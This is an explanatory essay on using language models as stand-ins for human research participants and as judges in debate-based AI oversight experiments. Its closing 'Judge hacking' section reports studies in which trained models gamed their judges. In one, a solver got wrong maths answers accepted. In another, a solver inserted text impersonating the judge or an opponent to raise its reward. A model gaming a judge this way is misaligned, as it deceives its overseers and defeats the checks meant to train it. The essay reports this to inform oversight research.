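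Training leakage can hide excessive rationality. Peng and colleagues tested the twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic study but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think that published accounts of the classic study influenced the twins' answers. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but elsewhere, too, the twins' answers usually agreed with the literature when it supported a clear prediction.

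Gao and colleagues checked for leakage by asking each model 100 times to write out the instructions for two games. The models did so correctly 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest, a famous game in which players guess a fraction of the average guess, but almost never for the money request game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, and memorization may have contributed to that result.

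This is a particular problem when researchers test simulated participants on classic experiments. A model may reproduce the human errors that psychologists have written about most, but answer more sensibly than people would in a new study. GPT-4's success with unpublished survey experiments does little to rule this out, because those experiments mostly measured responses to messages rather than mistakes in reasoning.

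### Following the words or the meaning

A good simulation should change its answers when, and only when, people would change theirs. Gao and colleagues found failures of both kinds. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in the money request game when the instructions were in Chinese, although the rules were identical. Chinese speakers might also play differently from the Israeli students, so some change could be realistic. The researchers then tried a version in which a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People asked for 19 more often in this version, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices.

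Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for the second kind of failure in moral judgements. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues suspected that this depended on familiar wording. They took 30 of the scenarios and altered each by a few words, or even a single letter, so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. These are some of the average ratings, where a negative number means that the act seemed wrong:

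| Original act, and the altered version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94; 0.48 | −3.90; −3.82 |
| Closing a lift on an elderly neighbour; on an elderly mosquito | −2.36; 1.22 | −3.47; −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying oneself things; before buying one's children food | 2.56; −0.32 | 3.70; 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information; taking his hand | −2.30; −1.16 | −3.94; −2.59 |
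| Copying a classmate's exam answers; copying their notes | −2.24; −1.27 | −3.80; −2.37 |

In the first three examples, people changed their minds but GPT-4's ratings hardly moved. Schröder and colleagues explain this by how models learn. Training on text leads a model to treat similar wording alike, but doesn't guarantee that it will treat similar meanings alike. This matters for new experiments because their wording can resemble old material even when the meaning is different.

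The ratings support this explanation only in part. GPT-4's ratings changed more than people's did for the wounded fighter and the classmate's notes, so it did not simply ignore the altered words. Some altered scenarios are also so odd that a model might treat them as misprints, which would give the same result as following familiar wording. A model is less likely to do this with the example about debts, which describes an ordinary situation. People were unsure whether it was right to pay debts before feeding one's children, while GPT-4 approved of this even more strongly than of the original scenario.

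GPT-4's answers to the altered scenarios also varied little. Its ratings of shaving the elder had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 2.26 for people. Schröder and colleagues report that even Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on human choices, differed notably from human ratings, and that models differed greatly from one another on the new items. They recommend checking a model against human answers for every new application.

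### Can better methods close the gap?

Anthis and colleagues group these problems into five challenges and argue that researchers can overcome them. Simulations need to match the variation among people (diversity), avoid systematic errors about particular groups (bias), and avoid the excessive agreeableness described above (sycophancy). The fourth challenge, alienness, is that a model reaches humanlike answers by processes unlike a person's. On personality tests, for example, models reproduce broad patterns but do worse on individual questions, and their traits correlate with one another more strongly than people's do. The fifth, generalisation, is staying accurate with new questions, methods and populations, where a simulation would be most useful. Anthis and colleagues are optimistic partly because most studies have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy.

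The psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist of science Lisa Messeri are much more doubtful. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, they warn that simulated participants could entrench the practices that keep research narrow, while making its findings seem to apply more widely than they do. Supporters hope simulated participants will instead let researchers study people they seldom reach. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) attributes the limits of simulated participants to how companies produce the models. A model reflects the viewpoints of its engineers and of the people represented in its training data. Companies such as OpenAI do not disclose that data, and they change their models without telling the researchers who use them.

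Some of this criticism is specific to commercial models. Crockett recommends open-source models with transparent documentation, which would let researchers inspect the training data and keep using the same version. But these models would still lack the views of people missing from the data.

The Columbia study gives each side some support. More personal information improved the correlation between twins and people, as Anthis and colleagues would expect. They also report that Park and colleagues' interview transcripts reduced the largest differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But in the Columbia study, twins were still less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, even with more than 500 answers from each person, as Crockett and Messeri would predict. The conventional model performed poorly too, which supports neither side because it suggests that some of the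 error would remain whatever language model researchers used.

Another possible remedy is to train the model on human answers. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons of the students who originally played the money request game. The distribution of its requests then did not differ significantly from the students'. They think that the model had only copied the data, and they point out that such training needs plentiful, representative human responses, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. For a group that researchers have rarely studied, someone would first have to collect those responses. The five challenges are therefore tractable in the sense that matters to Crockett and Messeri only if corrections learned from well-studied groups also work for rarely studied ones.

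*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique correct but incomplete. It distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them to make research with diverse human participants easier, and argues that the second use could widen the field. It does not rebut their objection to replacing participants.

Newer models have not clearly narrowed the gaps. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best overall results still came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0, which gave a correlation of 0.232. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research finding that models become more deterministic in such games as they become more capable, which would make the lack of variation worse. However, larger models predicted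 the spread of a group's answers better in *SimBench*, so progress may depend on whether researchers ask a model to describe a group or to answer as its individual members.

The results from Gao and colleagues and the GPT-4 ratings from Schröder and colleagues are weaker evidence about current models. Repeating the money request game with newer models would not be conclusive, because their training data may describe the game and how earlier models failed at it. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses a harder test, with variants that change the permitted range, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. The researchers build descriptions of players from human choices in 596 versions of the game, then try to predict 2,502 choices in 884 other versions. A model cannot predict these choices well just by reproducing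 those of the students in Tel Aviv.

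## When simulated answers can support a claim about people

Whether faults like these matter depends on what the researcher wants to claim and what other evidence supports the claim. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies. The first is to validate and then simulate. The researcher shows that a model's answers resemble people's in some studies, then uses the model alone in related ones. Researchers have used this strategy to generalise from a few trust games to human trust as a whole. The second is to simulate and then validate. The researcher tries out many possible studies on simulated participants and repeats the most promising ones with people. The third, statistical calibration, uses a sample of real responses to correct estimates made from simulated ones.

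The right strategy depends on whether the research is exploratory or confirmatory. Exploratory research looks for hypotheses worth testing, usually starting from a theory that allows many possible effects without implying any particular one. Hullman and colleagues imagine a researcher who thinks that mindfulness exercises lead students to study more by improving their sense of self-control. The researcher could choose from many exercises and many ways to measure studying, and probably only a few combinations would show an effect. Confirmatory research would test one stated hypothesis, such as that a particular exercise increases the hours students spend studying. It would use a method with known error rates, for example one that reports an effect in no more than 5% of cases where none exists.

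### Searching with simulations, testing with people

Simulating and then validating suits exploratory research. Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible mindfulness studies would show a real effect, and the researcher can run only 20. Choosing at random would find two of the ten on average. If the 20 studies with the best simulated results include six of the ten, the simulation has tripled the number of discoveries, even though the other 14 studies show no real effect. The evidence for the six comes entirely from the human studies, so the simulation's errors cannot undermine it, provided the researcher allows for having run 20 tests. However, the researcher will not find the four effects that the simulation missed.

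This strategy works less well when the real effects are small, as they often are in social science. A slight bias in the model can then hide an effect, reverse it or create one where none exists. Hullman and colleagues cite Manning and colleagues (2024), who simulated bargaining, auctions and other social situations. The simulations gave the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

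Researchers could also use simulations to decide which published findings most need repeating with people. Hullman and colleagues recommend this, although Jessica Hullman had been unenthusiastic in a May 2025 blog post, partly because deciding what counts as a successful replication is as arbitrary with simulations as with people. In a later post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), she suggests using a language model to challenge the researcher's expectations. The researcher could ask it to invent data in which the treatment has half the expected effect, or helps some people and harms others, and check whether the planned study would detect this. The invented data need only be possible, not accurate, because the researcher draws no conclusions about people from them.

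Validating a model against human data and then using it to simulate people's answers can help with exploratory work, but it cannot give the known error rates that confirmatory research needs. Even in a study where a model closely matches people overall, its individual answers may be wrong. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

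### When the model could simply replace people

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, identify two conditions that must hold for researchers to use a model's answers in place of human ones without correction. First, there must be no training leakage, so the model's training data cannot contain the test's questions or results. Second, the model's errors must not change the quantity being estimated.

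Leakage makes a model's accuracy on old questions a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 50 survey questions, and its training data include the published results for 40 of them. If the model is off by 3 points on those 40 and by 12 points on the other 10, its average error is 4.8 points. A researcher who expects an error of 4.8 points on a new question will underestimate the actual error by more than half.

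Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. With the same instruction, exact completions of financial headlines rose from 60 to 73 out of 10,000. These completions are stronger evidence of leakage than GPT-4o's ability to predict which bills passed. Its predictions for the House of Representatives were right 91% of the time, but so few bills pass that always predicting failure would have been right 93% of the time.

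A researcher can rule out leakage by using a model whose weights were published before the test material existed, or by using unpublished material. However, Hullman and colleagues note that the models that imitate people best are usually large commercial ones with undisclosed training data. Sending unpublished questions to a commercial model may also put them into its successor's training data.

Even without leakage, a model's errors can distort a conclusion if they are related to something the researcher is studying. Suppose a researcher asks equal numbers of two parties' voters how much they would donate to a charity, and the simulation overstates one party's donations by $2 and understates the other's by $2:

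| | Party A | Party B | Average | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | $20 | $17 | $18.50 | $3 |
| Simulated voters | $22 | $15 | $18.50 | $7 |

The errors average zero, so the simulation gets the overall average exactly right. But it adds $4 to the difference between the parties, which more than doubles it.

High accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another would answer yes, and a model gets 90% of the answers in each group right. If all its errors in the first group turn a no into a yes, and all its errors in the second do the opposite, the simulated figures are 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points instead of 10. Hullman and colleagues cite a less extreme case from Egami and colleagues (2024), who simulated a study using labels that were 90% accurate. The estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the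 true value only about 40% of the time instead of 95%. The usual calculation of these intervals allows for chance in who is sampled but not for errors in the labels, so adding more simulated answers makes the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model must reproduce human measurement exactly to replace it safely for every research question. A less accurate model might still be safe for a particular question, but the researcher would have to know how its errors relate to the variables being studied. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who knew this would hardly need the simulation.

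Results can also depend on the choice of model and prompt. Ludwig and colleagues used five OpenAI models and nine prompts to label financial headlines as good or bad news, then estimated how the labels related to share prices. Changing the model or prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. Without human answers to check against, a researcher could report whichever combination gave the result they preferred.

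### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Statistical calibration starts from a simple fact. In any population, the average real answer equals the average simulated answer plus the average difference between real and simulated answers. A researcher can estimate the average simulated answer cheaply, from a large number N of simulated participants. To estimate the average difference, the researcher needs a smaller number n of people, along with a simulated answer for each of them. If y is a real answer and f a simulated one,

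calibrated mean = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

where j runs over the N simulated participants and i over the n people.

Suppose 52% of 10,000 simulated participants say they would trust a chatbot's answer about their health. The researcher also asks 200 real people and simulates the same 200. Of the real people, 42% say yes, compared with 54% of their simulated versions. The simulation is 12 percentage points too high for this group, so the calibrated estimate is 52 − 12, or 40%.

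The simulated counterparts of the 200 real people were 2 points more trusting than the simulated participants as a whole, which suggests that the 200 are slightly more trusting than the population. The correction therefore lowers the 42% found among them to 40%. The model's general tendency to overstate trust does not affect this correction, because it raises both simulated figures equally.

Other errors do not bias the estimate either, as long as both groups are random samples from the same population and the researcher simulates them in the same way. This also protects against trying different models and prompts until one gives a welcome result, since they all then estimate the same human quantity. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) tested a correction of this kind on 18 tasks in which language models labelled text. The correction produced little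 bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

But the full correction can make an estimate less precise. If simulated answers are only weakly related to real ones, the 2-point gap between the simulated groups says little about the real people, and adjusting for all of it adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, in *PPI++* (2023), deal with this by giving the adjustment a weight, λ:

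weighted mean = mean of n real answers + λ × (mean of N simulated answers − mean of n simulated answers)

This estimate equals the calibrated mean above when λ = 1 and uses only the human answers when λ = 0. In the chatbot example, λ = 0.2 gives 42 + 0.2 × (52 − 54), or 41.6%.

The best weight minimises the estimate's variance, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another. Let σ² be the variance of people's answers, τ² the variance of simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

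variance = σ²/n − 2λρστ/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance with human answers alone. The second is the reduction that comes from simulated answers tracking real ones, and the third is the noise that the simulated answers add. The variance is smallest when

λ = (ρσ/τ) × N/(N + n)

which gives

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

The best weight depends on the correlation, as *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also notes. When the correlation is zero, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human sample. The simulation therefore cannot make the estimate less precise if the researcher uses the best weight. But the researcher has to estimate that weight from the data, so this guarantee holds only for reasonably large samples.

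### How many people a simulation is worth

Dividing n by the factor in brackets gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate on their own. For 200 people and 10,000 simulated participants, it depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
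| 0.3 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 385 |
| 0.8 | 537 |

The benefit grows slowly at first as the correlation rises, because it depends on the square of the correlation. Adding more simulated participants does little to help. Even an unlimited number could not raise the effective sample size above n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of human participants and ρ is the correlation. With 200 human participants and a correlation of 0.2, that limit is about 208.

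The Columbia digital twins had an average correlation of 0.197 with their human counterparts. With that correlation, adding 10,000 twins to a study of 200 people would improve precision about as much as adding eight more people. If the twins' answers varied as much as people's, using the full correction (λ = 1) would reduce the study's precision to that of about 123 people. The conventional model that Peng and colleagues trained on real answers to the new questions would not help much either. Its correlation was less than 0.29, which would give the study the precision of at most 218 people.

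Some outcomes will have above-average correlations, and twins could be more useful for those. Researchers should not use the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found for GPT-4 in this formula, because it compares the average effects of many treatments, whereas the formula requires the correlation between individual answers to the same question.

Calibration has produced small gains when applied to human behaviour. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. If the formula for an average also applies approximately to the effects in that study, the correlation between human and simulated decisions was about 0.35. In another project, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, the gain was at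 most 14%.

Better models could increase these gains, but people's inconsistency limits how much. Suppose people answer the same question twice and their two sets of answers correlate at 0.5. If the inconsistency is random, even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's usual answer would correlate at only about 0.71 with the answers they gave on one occasion. With that model, a sample of 200 people would give an estimate about as precise as 392 people would give without it.

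Language models are often more useful for labelling text than for simulating people, because trained readers tend to agree on the labels. Ludwig and colleagues simulated studies of 5,000 congressional bills in which only 250 had human labels. Combining the human labels with a model's labels gave more precise estimates than the human labels alone, for every model and prompt they tried. Researchers should not expect the same benefit when they simulate opinions and choices.

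### Mixed-subjects designs

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use calibration to plan experiments. They treat people's answers as the standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Their method helps a researcher decide how to divide a budget between human participants and simulated ones, which cost less but are less informative.

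In an experiment with two conditions, the researcher can correct the average in each condition separately and subtract one from the other. Each condition can have its own weight, because a model may predict people better in one than in the other. The researcher can also simulate each participant in both conditions, which is impossible with a real person who has already read the message. Whatever makes a simulated participant generally trusting then affects both answers and mostly disappears from the difference between them.

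van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, illustrate this with invented data in which the true effect is 0.3. Using 200 people alone, the estimated effect is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.76. Adding 1,000 simulated participants gives an estimate of 0.18 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.37. Both intervals contain the true effect, and the second is narrower. But the second also contains zero, so a researcher using the more precise method would not have found a significant effect. Calibration makes estimates more reliable over many studies, but cannot guarantee a better conclusion in any one of them.

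The same guide plans an experiment with a $5,000 budget, in which each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. It recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants. An experiment without simulated participants would need about 1,900 people to be as precise and would cost almost twice as much.

These savings depend on how accurate the simulation is. In the invented data, the correlation between simulated and human answers is about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other, far higher than for the Columbia twins. If the correlation were 0.2, 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants would estimate a simple average about as precisely as 1,006 people. The same budget would pay for 1,000 people without simulation. van Loon and Kanopka recommend first measuring the correlation in a pilot study.

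The correction also assumes that the human sample represents the population the researcher wants to describe. If all 200 people are students, calibration will shift the simulation towards students' answers, even if the 10,000 simulated participants match the whole country. Researchers can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this works only if they know which characteristics matter and the sample includes enough people who have them. They should avoid training the model on the human answers they use for the correction, because the model would then seem more accurate for those people than for everyone else.

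Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably would do just as well using those answers alone. In many studies, the researcher probably would. Calibration is more attractive when each participant is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research.

### Testing a family of scenarios

Calibration requires real answers to the question under study. Researchers also want to predict answers to questions nobody has been asked yet, which requires other evidence that a simulation will be accurate. Machine learning researchers usually fit a model to part of a dataset and test it on the rest. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) shows why this can be misleading.

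They imagine a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another, and suppose that people offer between $6 and $9. A prompt that tells a model to pick a random number from 6 to 9 would predict these offers well. It would also predict the offers of participants set aside for testing, because they played the same game. But it would be useless for a game with $5 to share. A prompt to be "self-interested but fair" might work in both games, but the researcher can find out only by testing it on a different game.

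Manning and Horton therefore test simulations on a family of games. They started from the money request game and wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning, then chose the mix that best matched the Tel Aviv students' choices. Months later, they defined 883,320 new games by combining different ranges of numbers, bonuses and rules for dividing the money. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

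In the average game, the simulated players gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the same model did without the special prompts. They also outperformed two standard theories of strategic behaviour by factors of 1.38 and 1.48. Since Manning and Horton chose the games at random, they can calculate a confidence interval for the simulation's average performance over all 883,320 games in the family. Training leakage does not invalidate this result, because any games the model had already seen would tend to appear in the sample in the same proportion as in the whole family.

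A researcher could test messages about health chatbots in the same way. Combining 10 sources, 20 claims and 10 formats would give 2,000 messages. The researcher could test a random 100 on people and measure how closely a simulation predicts their effects. The simulation's average error on those 100 would estimate its average error on the other 1,900. The researcher could then make a confirmatory claim about the simulation's accuracy across the family, but not about the effect of any one untested message, because some messages may have much larger errors than average and the researcher would not know which.

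### Groups and futures without human data

Some researchers hope to simulate people they cannot study, such as members of small or inaccessible groups, people in the past or future, or participants in experiments that would be unethical to run. A simulation would add most in these cases, but researchers have no real answers to correct it with. In her May 2025 post, Hullman asks how anyone could expect to accurately simulate a pattern of behaviour they have never observed. She thinks language models may fill in missing survey answers well, but sees less reason to expect success in new situations.

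A researcher with no answers from one group could borrow a correction from a group that has answered, but this assumes that the model makes the same errors about both. That assumption failed in Pew Research Center's survey on the strikes against Iran. The digital twins matched Democrats' approval exactly, so a correction based on Democrats would have been zero and would have left an error of 26 points for Republicans.

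Forecasts have the same problem. A correction based on this year's answers will work next year only if the model's errors stay the same. Those errors can change within months, as they did when Pew's twins failed to reproduce the fall in Republicans' approval of Trump between January and April. For an unstudied group or a future event, a simulation can suggest questions and possible answers, but it can't support a claim about what people think or do until some of them have answered.

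## Simulated judges in research on supervising stronger AI

In an oversight experiment, unlike an opinion poll, one of two answers is usually correct regardless of what people think, and the researcher knows which. A language model acting as the judge can therefore succeed by picking either the true answer or the answer a person would pick. Researchers mostly report how often the model picks the true answer, but whether their results apply to people depends on how well its choices match theirs.

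### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. In a typical experiment, the researcher takes a question with one true and one false answer and assigns each answer to a copy of the same strong language model. Each copy writes an opening argument, reads its opponent's and replies, often for three rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In training, the winner gets the higher reward. Researchers hope that a lie is easier to refute than to defend, so that a system trained to win learns to argue for the truth.

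The order of speaking can affect which side a judge favours. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's latest argument. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before writing, and has the last word. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge debates on moral and other subjective questions, and found that the sequential format strongly favoured the second speaker.

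Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for a single answer. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. Researchers assign the consultant the right answer about half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only about half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees an answer but no opponent's criticism of it.

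Besides saving money, using a language model as the judge lets the researcher choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters, by picking a more or less capable model. It also allows much larger experiments. In one of the studies described below, 507 people each judged a single case, while language models made more than 75,000 decisions.

Applying these results to human oversight assumes that what helps a weaker model judge a stronger one would also help a person. This assumption may fail because people and weak models make different kinds of errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, at least 70% of the model judges' errors were accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. A procedure that made these judges more suspicious would probably improve their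 verdicts, but it could worsen those of a person who was already too suspicious.

Researchers don't need to assume that a model judge resembles a person if a model will be the actual supervisor. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could plausibly use each generation of models to judge the next. An experiment with a weaker model as judge would then test the arrangement developers would use in practice.

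### What the early judges lacked

In the first experiments, short debates about reading-comprehension questions on long texts did not make human judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let only the debaters read the text, and human judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters.

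In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the text, a science-fiction story, from the judges, who were either people or weaker language models. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. People were more accurate than the model judges in every format.

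Hiding the story leaves the judge without facts that the debaters have, and each debater has a reason to report the ones that hurt the other side. A judge who could read the whole story might not need the debaters. People supervising a very capable AI system may instead have all the evidence but be unable to follow the reasoning.

In a second 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and others also tested model judges on tasks without a hidden text. Debate then did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In a compatible result, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong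 ones.

### Judges with opposing beliefs

People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

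Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of the consultancy sessions shows why a single adviser helped so little. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 37% of the time when it argued for the false answer. When a consultant argued against a verdict that had been correct, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Judges followed the consultant more often when it was right, but not by enough to offset the harm it did when it was wrong.

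Rahman and colleagues also gave language models persona prompts with human demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI.

That is a fair reading if the simulated judges will do the supervising, because a supervisor should be right as often as possible. But their higher accuracy makes them worse simulations of people. A researcher who used them to predict human performance would expect about 22 wrong verdicts in 100, whereas people gave 30.

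The models without personas matched people's accuracy almost exactly, but this does not show that they judged like people. Two judges who each judge 70 of 100 claims correctly might be wrong about the same 30, or about entirely different ones, and so disagree on 60. To find out how closely the models' judgements matched people's, a researcher has to compare their verdicts claim by claim.

### Measuring beliefs before the debate

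Carro and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of people and models as judges, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair has one true statement and one false statement that fits a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

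Each participant chose a statement, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with the correct general belief and half with the mistaken one. Each person judged only one case, so nothing they learned from one debate could affect their judgment of another.

Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right at the end, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

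A second group's results give the finding some support. These people read a debate before discussing it with others, and the debate alone raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. This gain was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but it was in the same direction, and accuracy after reading was further above chance.

In another experiment, participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. For example, someone who had learned from a debate about aviation policy that supersonic airliners existed might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, but the second figure was not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), so the result is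 compatible with considerable transfer or none.

The model judges gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues tested them first as they were, and then with a system prompt, a standing instruction, that assigned half of them the correct general belief and half the mistaken one:

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
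| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 79.0% | 52.3%, 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.9% | 53.8%, 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, 90.4% | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 50.3%, 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 52.5%, 53.8% |

Only three of the changes in the table are statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Three small open-source models did worse after debate, and one of them, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title, which says that weaker models do not correct their judgments, is too sweeping because whether they did depended on the model.

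The models' high starting accuracy makes them hard to compare with people. A judge that is right 85% of the time before the debate can gain at most 15 percentage points, and probably knows the relevant facts from its training data. A person who has never heard of mirror life can learn those facts from the debaters. The difference between people and models may therefore come from what they knew at the start rather than how they weigh arguments.

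Assigning beliefs brings the average down to about 50%, but it does not make the simulated judges behave like the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when assigned the correct belief and 13% when assigned the mistaken one. Rahman and colleagues' mainstream and sceptical participants differed much less, with initial accuracies of 64% and 62% in the debate sessions. Some of the larger gap is expected, because Carro and colleagues designed their false statements to appeal to people with the mistaken belief. Even so, the 78-point gap looks like the exaggerated difference between parties that Pew Research Center found in its digital twins.

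The instruction may also have affected how much the judges changed their views. The judges had to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might find these demands contradictory. A judge that keeps its mistaken belief after a good argument may be unpersuaded, or it may just be playing its assigned role.

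They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small models too weak to follow the arguments. But people were presumably furthest behind the debaters on these subjects, and they still benefited from debate. If so, people differ from weaker language models in more than their level of ability, and researchers cannot rely on a single scale of ability to choose a model to stand in for a person.

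### Judge hacking

Debaters in these experiments followed instructions and did not learn from winning. If debaters are trained to win and the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake, training rewards them for causing it. Researchers call this judge hacking. It can begin with a debater adapting its case to the judge. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models that could choose which side to defend tended to choose the one that the judge described to them would favour, even when they had previously taken the opposite view.

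In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with a second model as the judge and no opponent to point out errors. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution was sound until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. More accurate judges were fooled less. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and the share of correct answers stayed at 33%.

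Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If the solver won six votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

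Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its answers contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and rewarding correct answers directly.

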